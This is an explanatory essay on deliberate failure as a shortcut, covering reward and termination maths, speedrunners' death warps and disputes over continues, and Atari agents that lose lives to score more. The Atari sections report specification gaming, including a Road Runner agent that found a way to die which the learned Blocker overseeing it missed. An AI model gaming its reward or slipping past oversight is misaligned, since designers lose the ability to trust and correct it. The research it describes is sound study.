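# When failing pays: agents that use death, failure and resets as shortcuts

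## What a reset can be worth to an agent

A player, or a computer program pursuing a goal, may fail on purpose because the consequences are useful. This works when failure is not final. Many video games bring a dead character back at an earlier point with some of its progress intact, and speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, kill their own characters to avoid walking. Programs that learn games by trial and error have found similar tricks on their own, and so have agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

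In the game Gestalt, a character who runs out of health reappears at the last save point the player activated, but keeps the experience, items and story progress gained since. Speedrunners use this as a shortcut called a death warp. In an area called the Scrap Sea, the player normally travels a long way in, beats a boss, collects a new attack and walks back to a hut. In *Death Warp Skips*, the speedrunner Sethlon recommends ignoring every save point on the way in, beating the boss and then immediately losing all health, so that the character reappears at the hut with the boss already beaten.

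This death is worth having because the walk back is long. Working out when such a trade benefits the agent requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its own behaviour.

### States, rewards and values

An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in a state (its position, its health, where the enemies are), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number calculated by the reward function. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says the reward function "essentially defines the task", because the agent learns only how to make its total reward large. If a designer wants something but leaves it out of the reward function, the agent has no reason to provide it.

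The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 at the end of a task is worth 0.86 to an agent that finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. A discounting agent therefore has a reason to finish sooner even without a penalty for delay. At γ = 0, it considers only the next reward. Murphy also interprets γ as a probability, so γ = 0.99 means assuming a 1% chance at each step that the interaction is about to end.

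A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function, V, gives the agent's expected return from a state if it follows a given policy from there on. Much of what follows compares the value of staying alive with the value of dying and coming back.

The death itself need not carry any reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake". *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines instrumental value as the value a thing has because of its effects on other things. Sethlon's death warp has only instrumental value, because a runner who could teleport to the hut would do that instead.

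### Termination, respawn and restart

People use "death" and "reset" for several different events, and the agent's incentives depend on which one they mean.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end that the environment sets. Termination is that end, and nothing after it counts towards the score. Murphy defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself with a reward of 0, which makes the return from that point zero. The zero is visible in ordinary training code. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, written for users of a software library of practice environments, has this formula for the number towards which a learning agent adjusts its estimate:

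target = reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × value of the next state

When "terminated" is 1, the formula counts no future reward. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that if an episode stops only because it reaches a time limit, the estimated value of its last state should still count. The agent does not observe the limit, and that state could have led to others. The older version of the formula had one flag, "done", in place of "terminated". Code that set "done" to 1 at a time limit trained the agent as if no reward could follow.

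A respawn returns the agent to play after a death, within the same episode and usually at a checkpoint. The score keeps accumulating. Carry-over is whatever persists after the death, such as items, points or the defeat of a boss.

A restart is a fresh attempt begun from outside the task, by a person, a script or the agent itself. "Reset" covers both respawns and restarts. In robot learning, a reset commonly means that someone puts the equipment back by hand. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a second learned policy tries to return the agent to its starting position, and the system requests a manual reset only after that policy has failed a set number of times in a row. On a pushing task, the method needed 64% fewer manual resets than standard practice would have, even when the policy was allowed only one try. Allowing four tries cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered reward by less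 than a quarter.

Now take an agent whose score stops at death. It cannot be after anything that comes next, however good the next attempt turns out to be. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, gave agents in small grid environments −1 for every step and +50 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. Put such an agent 60 steps from its goal, and three steps from a pit that ends the episode. Walking on comes to 50 − 60 = −10. The pit comes to −3, so the agent should jump. An onlooker might suppose that it wants a fresh start somewhere better, and the next episode may indeed begin somewhere better, but none of that episode's reward entered the sum. The behaviour is termination-seeking: ending the episode because going on is expected to score worse than stopping. Reset-seeking means failing because of what the reset brings, and it requires a score that continues past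 the failure. (The arithmetic also depends on the sign of the rewards, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows for an idealised agent.)

The designer chooses where the episode ends. If someone trained an agent on Gestalt and ended the episode at every death, the agent would have no reason to learn Sethlon's route, because the route reaches the hut after a death, and anything after that death would be worth zero to the agent.

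### The break-even rule

For an agent that wants only to reach a goal quickly, dying pays when

time to die + respawn delay + time from the checkpoint to the goal < time from here to the goal.

Suppose an agent is 40 steps from the goal, the checkpoint is 10 steps from the goal, dying takes 3 steps and respawning takes 5. Dying gets the agent to the goal in 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 steps, which is 22 fewer than going directly. Dying is the faster route as long as respawning takes fewer than 27 steps, the delay at which both routes take 40. If a designer raised the delay from 5 steps to 20, dying would still be faster, at 33 steps.

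Speedrunners measure whether a deliberate death saves more time than it takes. On a level called Vertigo, a player who dies straight away can start moving early enough to get through the first cycle of some swinging spike balls, and so catches a moving platform one cycle sooner. In *Vertigo IL Death Abuse Time Save*, jocloud31 put the saving at 4.917 seconds and the wait between death and regaining control at 2.233 seconds, so the trick saves time only if the player dies within 2.684 seconds. jocloud31 died in under 2 seconds, for a net gain of about three quarters of a second.

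This requires the player to catch the cycle every time. If a miss forfeits the whole 4.917 seconds, a two-second death saves time on average only for a player who succeeds in more than about 86% of attempts. The average hardly matters to a player chasing a record on a single level, who can discard bad attempts.

### The rule in terms of value

Counting steps works when time is all the agent cares about. The general form compares values:

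reward collected while dying and waiting + γⁿ × V(checkpoint, with carry-over) > V(here, staying alive)

Here n is the number of steps spent dying and waiting, and the first term includes any penalty for death. Both values assume the agent plays as well as it can afterwards. With the rewards Leike and colleagues used, the worked example gives −8 + (50 − 10) = 32 for dying and 50 − 40 = 10 for walking. The difference is 22, which is the number of steps saved.

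Discounting can change which route is better. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty per step. At γ = 0.99, dying is worth 0.83 and walking 0.67, so a penalty of 0.1 for each death would not make walking better. At γ = 0.8, both routes are worth almost nothing at the start because the goal is so far away. Dying is better by less than 0.02, so the same penalty, discounted to about 0.05 because death is three steps away, is enough to make the agent walk. At γ = 1, both routes are worth exactly 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

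The value of a reset often depends on what carries over. In the Scrap Sea, a player who dies just after defeating the boss returns to the save point and skips a walk, but one who dies just before defeating it has to repeat the whole trip from the same save point. Even momentum can carry over. In *Respawn Boosting*, ZUltra3166 describes a game in which the player runs into lava, reappears at the last checkpoint, jumps at that instant, and keeps the speed they had before dying.

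A reset can change several things besides the distance to the goal:

- Place: in Frogger Beyond, as LivinLikeLoca, in *Death Warps*, notes, some checkpoints lie close to the goal or to a path leading to a key.
- Resources: health, ammunition or money may come back at a higher level than before the death.
- Hazards: dying in Frogger Beyond can also cancel a boss's animations and attack sequences.
- Clocks: *Any% (NTSC-U)*, a guide to Crash Bandicoot, lists deaths that bring moving pillars round at a better moment.
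- Luck: random events may come out differently the next time.
- Running penalties: a cost that builds up with every step may stop, or start again from zero.

### Telling a deliberate failure from a mistake

Agents often die by accident, and some of these accidents happen to benefit them. Calling a failure deliberate therefore requires evidence that the benefit explains it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that doesn't require knowing an agent's thoughts. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure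 to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect. A speedrunner who could teleport straight to the hut would stop dying in the Scrap Sea, so reaching the hut is intended. The death also counts as intended, because on this account the necessary means to an intended end are intended too.

One way to apply the definition is to give the agent the benefit for free, or take it away, and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a game whose coin normally sits at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one such agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course. The equivalent test for deliberate death is to move the checkpoint, or wipe what the agent keeps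 after dying, and count the deaths again. Speedrunning offers a natural version of this test. In one category of Dustforce, players must finish every level without breaking their combo, and TASVideos' *Dustforce DX* lists death warps among the techniques this rules out. The rule adds a penalty for dying rather than removing the benefit, but it likewise makes dying no longer worthwhile.

Such tests can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It may instead have failed to recognise the instructions until C-4 was mentioned, or the mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence changed more than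 the one outcome it was supposed to guarantee. Moving a checkpoint to test for reset-seeking carries a similar risk, because it changes the agent's surroundings after accidental deaths as well as deliberate ones.

Stated reasons are weaker evidence, though they are sometimes conclusive. Sethlon explains the purpose of the death in advance and has the player walk past working save points to prepare for it, which nobody trying to survive would do. A network that maps screen images to button presses produces no stated reasons. Language models often write out their reasons, and this text is some evidence, but it may omit what actually caused the choice.

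Repetition can also suggest that an agent is using death as a shortcut. The learning agent in *Trial without Error* (2017) dies at a precise time in the Atari game Road Runner and so replays a high-scoring stretch. Such consistent timing is hard to attribute to bad luck, but it could still come from incompetence, since an agent that cannot clear a certain gap will also die in the same spot on every run. Repeated deaths are persuasive evidence when they also increase the agent's reward, and more so if they stop once they no longer increase it.

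### When deliberate failure is specification gaming

Even a clearly deliberate failure may be acceptable. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

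Leike and colleagues make the same distinction with a reward function, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers want. Deliberate failure is gaming when it raises reward without raising performance. The 18-step route scores better on both functions, and is a good solution, if the designer wants the goal reached quickly and doesn't mind a death on the way. But if the designer wanted to know whether the agent could cross the 40 steps of difficult ground, the route doesn't show that.

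Krakovna and colleagues accept that the label depends on what the designer wants. They write that for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, the use of a loophole is unimportant and even a good sign. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and admit they have no objective way to tell them apart.

Whether a reset shortcut is acceptable can also depend on whether one goes by the players' intention or the developer's. Speedrunners of ZUltra3166's game allow respawn boosting everywhere, but the developer removed it in version 0.3, so anyone who wants to use it has to play version 0.1 or 0.2.

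## Deliberate death in speedrunning

Speedrunners have left a long record of deliberate deaths, usually noting what each death was for and often how much time it saved. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) traces the hobby to the 1990s, when games began to record players' times. By late 2025, speedrun.com, the most popular site for sharing runs, hosted more than 5.4 million.

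A run usually ends when the credits roll, or at the last moment the player has control. Runners compete within categories. Any% allows any route to the end, while 100% also requires most of the optional objectives. Other categories ban particular techniques, and individual-level runs time a single level. Each game's players set and revise these rules, and a death that helps in one category can be useless or forbidden in another.

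In a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, the author writes the controller inputs in advance, often frame by frame, and software plays them back. A frame is one refresh of the picture, typically about a sixtieth of a second. Cook and colleagues stress that people work these runs out by hand, without AI search. Some authors do use simple search programs. A bot helped shorten one run of King's Bounty by 14 frames on TASVideos, a site that publishes tool-assisted runs. Authors submit their runs to the site with notes explaining them, viewers comment, and a judge accepts or rejects each run.

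### Deaths that move the player

In the NES game Rygar, the player has a long walk back after beating a boss called Dorago. In a run lasting 15 minutes and 43 seconds, Lord Tom deliberately dies there instead, which saves about a minute, according to Lord Tom's notes on TASVideos. Rygar comes back with no mind points, which his spells require, so Lord Tom can't use an attack that would have saved about two seconds in the final battle.

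A death warp can also move a player forward. TASVideos' *Common tricks*, a checklist for authors, describes a two-player run of the shooting game Super C in which both players die repeatedly in level 5. Each new life starts at the top of the screen, so the players move up by dying instead of climbing.

Some runners choose which version of a game to play based on its death warps. A runner who made a complete run through the story mode of Super Smash Bros. Brawl explains on TASVideos that the European version has two death warps that the other version lacks, and that all other differences are cosmetic. Only the death warps could therefore have made the European version faster, which is unusually clear evidence that the runner chose that version in order to use them.

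The platform game VVVVVV has a "suicide" button meant to rescue players whom a glitch has trapped in the scenery, but speedrunners use it to move around the game. The run comments in *VVVVVV* (2013), from the forum of the site Speed Demos Archive, describe most of one player's 23 deaths as intentional. They also point out that the game's statistics screen is broken, since it shows 49 deaths in a single area. Anyone using death counters to study deliberate death would therefore have to watch the runs as well.

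### Deaths that change resources

A new life often comes with a fixed amount of health and standard equipment, which may be better or worse than what the player had before. In the arcade shooter Metal Slug, dying refills the player's bombs but takes away any special weapon. A contributor to *New Game Objectives*, a discussion on the TASVideos forum, suggested that a player with unlimited credits could keep dying to throw more bombs at the bosses. Another replied that the special weapons probably do more damage per shot than the bombs, and that respawning takes time.

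Whether a deliberate death saves time depends on the fight. In *Submission #2985*, X2poet (2011) reports trying about ten combinations of weapons and bombs for one boss in Metal Slug X, an updated release of Metal Slug 2, as well as about twenty versions without a death. In the submitted version, a player dies repeatedly in a section with a train and ends up with 20 bombs and two machine guns. That mission took 400 fewer frames than in the previous run, a saving of nearly seven seconds. The deaths do not account for all of the saving, since X2poet calls two shots from a flame weapon the key to the boss fight.

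Sometimes the player benefits because a character stays dead. Old consoles slow down when they have too much to draw, so in a two-player run of Shadow of the Ninja on TASVideos, the author kills off one character whenever only one is needed. Dead party members in a role-playing game can also save time, because the game no longer pauses for their commands.

These last deaths cause no reset. They are useful because the player who chooses them is not the character who dies. In Shadow of the Ninja, a player holding both controllers loses one character and keeps playing with the other. Every speedrunner is likewise separate from the character, though less visibly, as when Lord Tom keeps playing after Rygar dies.

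### Game overs and console resets

In many games, losing the last life causes a game over, which can be more useful to a speedrunner than an ordinary death. TASVideos' checklist gives the example of "Treasure Planer" (apparently a misspelling of Treasure Planet), where a death and a game over return the player to different checkpoints. Neither removes key items or undoes story progress. In the second level, runners therefore get a game over on purpose, which puts them closer to their next destination and saves a walk through several rooms.

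In the brick-breaking game Arkanoid, a deliberate game over can let the player skip levels. The game demonstrates one of its levels while nobody is playing, and a programming error lets a player who continues after a game over start from the level it last showed. A run that TASVideos published in 2007 spends about a minute doing nothing meaningful, reaches the game over screen, and then starts playing at level 23.

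Runners can also reset the console. According to TASVideos, they usually do this when a game saves automatically after a level and then shows a long cutscene. Resetting after the save skips the cutscene and keeps the progress. The runner's clock keeps running through the reset, so time spent on title screens and menus reduces the time saved, just as a respawn delay would.

In Metroid, players can restart from within the game, without the reset button, by pressing Up and A together on the second controller. A run that TASVideos published in 2008 uses this to avoid backtracking, as a death warp would, but without the character dying.

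Resetting in the middle of a save is riskier. It usually leaves a damaged file that the game won't load, but if the reset is timed carefully, the game may load the file and then behave in ways its designers never planned. TASVideos labels inichi's 21-minute run of Chrono Trigger, a game that normally takes days to finish, as using both a restart and corrupted save data.

### Dying at a doorway

Other tricks depend on what else happens at the moment of death. A game divided into areas loads the next one when the character touches an invisible boundary called a load zone. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Death through Load Zones* describes a trick in The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess in which Link, the hero, dies on the same frame as he touches a load zone. The game loads the new area first, and Link dies there. A game over takes priority over a cutscene, so any cutscene that should have played on arrival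 cannot start, and the player may end up in a version of the area that is normally out of reach.

For this to work, Link needs half a heart of health or less, and something has to kill him on exactly the right frame. A bomb throws him into the air, which is a problem when the boundary is on the ground. In those cases, the player has Link slide into the boundary from his horse, because the explosion does not lift him while he is sliding.

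Speedrunners can also combine a deliberate death with a revival. In Ocarina of Time, an older game in the same series, Link can carry a fairy that revives him when he dies. GamesRadar's *The Legend of Zelda* (2025) describes a trick, shown by the speedrunner ZFG in July 2025, for skipping most of the Fire Temple dungeon. Just before a countdown kills Link, the player uses his grappling hook to launch him towards the top of the temple. He barely crosses into the next load zone before he dies, and the fairy revives him there. This saves more than two minutes in categories that include the temple; the record for finishing all the dungeons stood at just under 72 minutes.

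In one platform game, each level ends when the character reaches Princess Lechuga, even if the character is dead. SNeaky's *List of Death Abuses* names several levels in which an enemy's shot kills the character and throws the body into the princess, completing the level. The runner benefits from the push without losing time to a respawn.

### The Vertigo calculation

jocloud31's three-quarters of a second on the level Vertigo comes from Cat Bird, a platform game for phones. Gamezebo's *Cat Bird Review* notes that the game has no limit on lives and merely counts the player's deaths. A runner who does not care about that count pays for a death only in time, which makes the calculation simple.

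By jocloud31's figures, a death that takes t seconds saves a net 2.684 − t seconds compared with staying alive. A death after one second saves 1.684 seconds, a death after two saves 0.684, and a death after three loses 0.316.

The early start is possible because after a death, the player can move before the picture has finished fading in. jocloud31 thinks players probably can't reach the first opening between the spike balls without this head start.

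The early control also makes the timing hard to measure. jocloud31 took the length of the wait after death from other people's research and warns that the timing isn't very scientific. An error of 0.7 seconds in that wait, or in the time saved on the platform, would wipe out the gain from a two-second death. jocloud31 recommends the trick only for individual-level runs and sees no use for it in runs of a whole world or the whole game. That seems right, since a player partway through a long run cannot discard a missed cycle and try again.

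### A timer that stops at death

All these deaths make the player faster, or at least could. *Some IL "glitches"/tricks* on speedrun.com describes one that only shortens the recorded time. In the game it covers, the player clears a level by hitting every enemy with throwing stars. Dying stops the level's timer, but a star already in the air keeps flying, and if it hits the last enemy, the level counts as complete. The recorded time then ends at the player's death instead of when the last enemy fell, a difference of about a second on one level.

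Dying saves the player no real time, so the contributor calls the trick almost useless for runs timed in real time. The fault is in how the game measures time. Letting the timer run until the last enemy falls would fix it without changing the gameplay, whereas removing the star's ability to kill after its thrower dies would fix it by changing the gameplay.

Cat Bird has a similar weakness that doesn't involve dying. TheHSbF6Leo explains in *Glitch and exploit collection* that pressing the reset key while leaving the last level of a time trial sets the timer to a lower value. Another trick pauses the timer between levels while the game continues.

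The timer that stops at death has one use in real-time runs. In certain multi-level challenges, the game plays an animation when a player beats their own best time. A runner trying to finish everything in the game can use deaths to ensure a worse time and so skip the animation. TASVideos gives related advice for games that count up the player's points at the end of a level, which is to collect fewer points so that the counting takes less time.

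### The dispute over continues

In an arcade game, a player who runs out of lives sees the game over screen and can then insert another coin to continue. X2poet's run of Metal Slug X, submitted to TASVideos in January 2011, deliberately used up a player's lives to continue with better equipment. It started an argument about whether such a run had beaten the game.

moozooh, a senior moderator, thought not. Lives are limited and continues are not, moozooh argued in *New Game Objectives*, so a game over invalidates whatever the player achieves afterwards. Using continues for speed was "getting the game to beat you faster" in order to collect the insurance. moozooh also had some evidence that arcade designers saw it this way. Most arcade games reset the score after a continue but leave a 1 in the last digit, and raise that digit with each further continue, so that anyone reading the score can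 tell. Another participant had never heard of this practice, and moozooh accepted that it was less common on home consoles, where continues cost nothing.

Mothrayas, another contributor, argued that a speedrun should finish the game as fast as possible, no matter how many deaths or game overs that takes. The site's owner, adelikat, added that a TAS represents a perfect player, who would logically also have unlimited money.

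This dispute comes from a disagreement about where the episode ends. moozooh treats the game over as a termination, after which nothing can count, while Mothrayas treats it as a respawn that costs a coin. The program's behavior can't settle the disagreement, because the player can continue after a game over on either view.

Both sides had trouble making their principle fit what TASVideos already accepted. adelikat pointed out that Rygar has only one life, so every death in it is a game over, and that the site had published runs containing game overs since 2004. moozooh had not known this and was disappointed, but asked why nobody uses cheat codes if only time matters. Mothrayas answered that viewers don't want to watch someone skip 90% of a game by typing in a password. This answer gave up the claim that only time counts, because it appealed to what viewers enjoy. moozooh then asked how using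 a password differs from skipping 90% of the game with a glitch, since both are button presses that make the game behave in a certain way.

One participant suggested separating free continues from those that reward the player for spending more money. That distinction would keep the Rygar runs and exclude the Metal Slug ones. moozooh rejected it because the objection had never been about money.

DarkKobold, the judge who ruled on X2poet's submission, did care about the money. A death alone would have restored the grenades, DarkKobold wrote, but a continue also gave the player a free heavy machine gun, which is more than a player has at the start. Paying for a stronger position was therefore like using a cheat code. DarkKobold's main objection was less principled: the player died several times in the same place just to reach the continue, and it looked sloppy. X2poet could have set the number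 of lives to one in the menu, or spread the deaths out and used the refilled grenades elsewhere. (DarkKobold also objected to the difficulty setting, and could not get the recording to play back properly.)

A month later X2poet tried again with *Submission #3025* (X2poet, 2011), a 12:23.17 run of the original Metal Slug that listed "Feeding coins mid-game" among its features. DarkKobold locked the discussion when it got out of hand, concluded that the community wanted to decide on such runs for itself, and rejected the run because viewers had not liked it. The Metal Slug X run was reconsidered, with no better result. One viewer on TASVideos would not complain about well-used deaths but still found continues "inexcusable".

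X2poet's next run of the original game took 12:10.23, nearly 13 seconds less than the earlier run. DarkKobold concluded from its reception that people preferred Metal Slug runs without deaths. If the two runs used the same settings, using continues was not the fastest method.

### Labels for chosen deaths

TASVideos already had labels for deliberate death when this argument began, and one of the first people to reply said those labels were enough. The site marks a run "Uses death to save time" if dying helps it finish sooner, and "Forgoes time-saving death" if its author could have saved time by dying but chose not to. A similar pair of labels covers restarts, whether by the reset button, by switching the console off and on, or by button combinations like Metroid's.

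Viewers want a TAS to look flawless and to be as fast as possible. A run can usually do both, but the two goals conflict when dying saves time. A character who walks into an enemy and dies looks badly played, even when the author planned the death to the exact frame. The two labels let the site publish both kinds of run, so viewers can choose.

They also make comparisons fairer. A commenter on Lord Tom's run at TASVideos recalled that players of Rygar had once taken "warpless" to mean "without dying", because dying was then the only known way to warp to the final boss. Walker Boh set the earlier record on that understanding. Lord Tom's run beat it by 283 seconds, about a minute of which came from a death that Walker Boh had thought was against the rules. The commenter found this a little unfair, but accepted that opinion had changed and that anything that shortened a run was now fine.

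As that view spread, some contributors came to see a label for doing the fastest thing as redundant. In *New "pausing" movie category?*, one of them recalled the site dropping its label for taking damage to save time because a modern TAS should do whatever is fastest. The label for *not* taking damage was still informative to viewers. It is harder to apply, though, because a death is visible to anyone watching, while noticing that the author avoided one requires having worked out the faster route.

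The wording has changed too. The label in Lord Tom's notes is "Uses death as a shortcut", and other runs on TASVideos have "Uses intentional deaths". The last is the broadest, since a death can be intentional without being a shortcut or saving time.

### How far to trust the record

This evidence is about as strong as it could be for the basic claim that players die on purpose because it helps. They announce the death beforehand, explain its purpose and often measure the time it saves. A TAS is also a file of inputs that other people can play back and try to improve, although DarkKobold's difficulties with Metal Slug X show that this doesn't always work.

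There is much less evidence about how often deliberate death saves time. People mostly write guides to tricks that work, and nobody lists every point where a runner considered dying and decided against it. TheHSbF6Leo did set out to collect as many Cat Bird glitches as possible, useful or not. ZeldaSpeedRuns describes a death that leaves Link with a creature stuck to his arm, which has no known use, and another trick that would save time if Link could take out a bomb in the middle of town. But these are enthusiasts' collections of curiosities, and they don't give a success rate.

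Runners also search games in a way that few other players would. They know where the checkpoints are and what the game keeps after a death, and they may study one game for decades. They found the Fire Temple skip when Ocarina of Time was 27 years old. They also reuse ideas from earlier games. TASVideos tells authors to try every trick on its checklist, which includes dying. So the same idea appearing in a hundred games doesn't mean that a hundred people thought of it independently.

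Players find some tricks without a plan. Lord Tom found a shortcut in Rygar by running the game at eight times normal speed, mashing the buttons and watching for anything strange. The shortcut, which goes through a wall and doesn't involve dying, saved more than a minute and a half. A plain death warp should be easier to find by chance, because every accidental death shows the player where the game puts them afterwards. Load-zone deaths should be harder, because the player has to die on one particular frame, and little unusual happens if they die a frame earlier or later.

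Which of these tricks a game-playing program could find depends partly on its controls. Cook and colleagues note that researchers usually restrict the actions available to their programs. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames a second, but a well-known competition for Mario-playing programs had them choose an action only 25 times a second. That is too seldom for tricks that depend on a single frame, but often enough to walk into an enemy at roughly the right time.

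## Atari agents that lose lives to score more

Learning agents have also learned to die on purpose, and the best-known cases date from 2017 and 2018. Researchers were then training agents on games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The agents typically received only the screen image and the points, and chose an action every fourth frame, about 15 times a second. Later programs play these games far better. Grace (2020) noted in *Atari early* that by April 2020 DeepMind had announced that its Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark.

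### Lives, score and game over

Most of this research uses a collection of Atari games that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) opened to learning programs through a common interface. The agent's rewards are the points it gains. An episode starts from the game's opening state and usually ends at game over. Researchers compare agents by their total score for an episode, but according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), most agents discount later points in training, and some replace every gain with 1 and every loss with −1, which is called clipping.

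An agent that loses a life in such a game respawns and keeps playing, but researchers can treat the loss as the end of an episode during training. DQN, the program that made these games a popular benchmark in 2015, was trained with episodes that ended at every lost life, although its test games continued until game over.

Ending episodes at each lost life, rather than only at game over, changes the value of a death in training. Suppose an agent is about to lose a life and can expect 50 more points from the next one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the training formula values the death at 49.5 points if episodes end only at game over, and at zero if they end at each lost life.

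Ending episodes at each lost life prevents the agent from learning what losing a life leads to. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms where points are rare. It averaged 1,127 points when episodes ended at game over and 142.5 when they ended at each lost life. In these tests, the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. Without this randomness, the paper gives the same average, 273.7, under both rules, so the effect may depend on the randomness, or one of the numbers may be a copying error.

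Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, found that ending episodes at each lost life improved scores in some simpler games, and that the choice could change reported results dramatically. The published versions of four well-known agents had used this rule. Castro and colleagues turned it off by default in their software, as Machado and colleagues had recommended. Some researchers kept using it, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still argued against it on the grounds that it gives the agent game-specific knowledge.

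### Road Runner: dying to replay a level

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases through the desert. According to the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner*, the bird starts with three lives and scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. *Trial without Error*, by William Saunders and three colleagues, describes an agent whose well-timed deaths happen on level 1. The game then makes the agent repeat part of that level, where it scores more than it would on level 2.

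Replaying level 1 scores more than moving on only because the agent plays level 2 badly. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets little practice at it. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though much better strategies exist. Unless the game awards extra lives, an agent with three lives can replay the level only twice, because the third death ends the episode.

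Before Saunders and colleagues described the trick, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues had listed Road Runner among eight games in which simple agents find a "score exploit", meaning that they maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. That list doesn't mention dying.

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent that learned the game without ever dying on level 1, where it can avoid the coyote by running away. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the game at reduced speed and blocked any action that was about to cause a death, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it to supervise the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

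Without oversight, the agent died about once every 200 frames. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, until the agent, exploring at random, found a way to die that the Blocker did not recognise. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. Deaths under this Blocker averaged one every 500 frames. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. The rate fell to about one death every 10,000 frames, 50 times lower than without oversight.

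The agent's reward helps distinguish the exploit from ordinary failures. Before the agent learned to wait in the corner, the early Blocker let through several bursts of deaths. Reward fell during those bursts, so Saunders and colleagues did not count them as the exploit.

They also tried penalising deaths without blocking them. The penalty was 15,000 larger than the best score the agents achieved without oversight, so no replay could make a death worthwhile. The penalised agent died much less often than one with no oversight, but it never stopped dying. At random times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly. In Pong, the researchers traced similar relapses to the network forgetting about the penalty and having to repeat the mistake to relearn it. Some of the deaths in Road Runner may have the same cause, which would make a count of deaths a poor measure of the exploit. The agent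 with a Blocker learned faster than the penalised one and earned much more reward.

*Trial without Error* plots these rewards as curves and doesn't list totals. Road Runner agents trained by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues averaged between about 25,000 and 51,000 points. Papers With Code 2's *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Road Runner* lists far higher scores for later programs, including about 613,000 for MuZero and 999,999 for a 2022 program called GDI-H3. The early agents therefore collected a small fraction of the available points. Total scores don't show whether the later programs also die on purpose.

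### Q\*bert: jumping off with an enemy behind

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play it using an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate the value of states. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each play an episode, and combined the 50 best into the next network, giving the top scorers the most weight.

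The researchers made two choices that favoured losing lives to score more. They let each episode run through several lives, so that agents could learn strategies spanning more than one. They also left rewards unclipped. Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) lists 25 points for changing a cube and 500 for luring an enemy called Coily off the pyramid, and clipping would have reduced each reward to 1.

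One of the agents learned this routine:

1. It collects some points at the start, then stops trying to complete the level.
2. It waits until the enemy following it is right beside it.
3. It jumps off the pyramid. The enemy jumps after it and dies, which is worth 500 points if the enemy is Coily.
4. It loses a life but, according to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, earns enough points to gain another.
5. It returns to play and repeats the routine from step 2.

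Completing a round earns a bonus of 3,100 points, so seven of these jumps are worth more than the bonus. The agent also never has to learn the later rounds.

Step 4 is doubtful. The manual lists extra lives for completing rounds, one after the first five and another after every four more, but none for scoring points. Human players also know a bug that looks very similar. According to the Atari Compendium, a player who jumps off the top right of the pyramid with Coily close behind doesn't lose a life, and can repeat this until the score counter rolls over at 100,000. Each jump scores 500 points, so this takes about 200 jumps. The match is imperfect, because the picture in *Back to Basics* shows the agent in the upper left of the screen.

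If the agent was using this bug, it never gave up a life, and the routine only looks like a series of deliberate deaths. Either way, each cycle leaves the agent with more points and as many lives as before, so it can raise its score by repeating the cycle. Anyone could check whether the agent gives up a life by watching the number of lives during one cycle.

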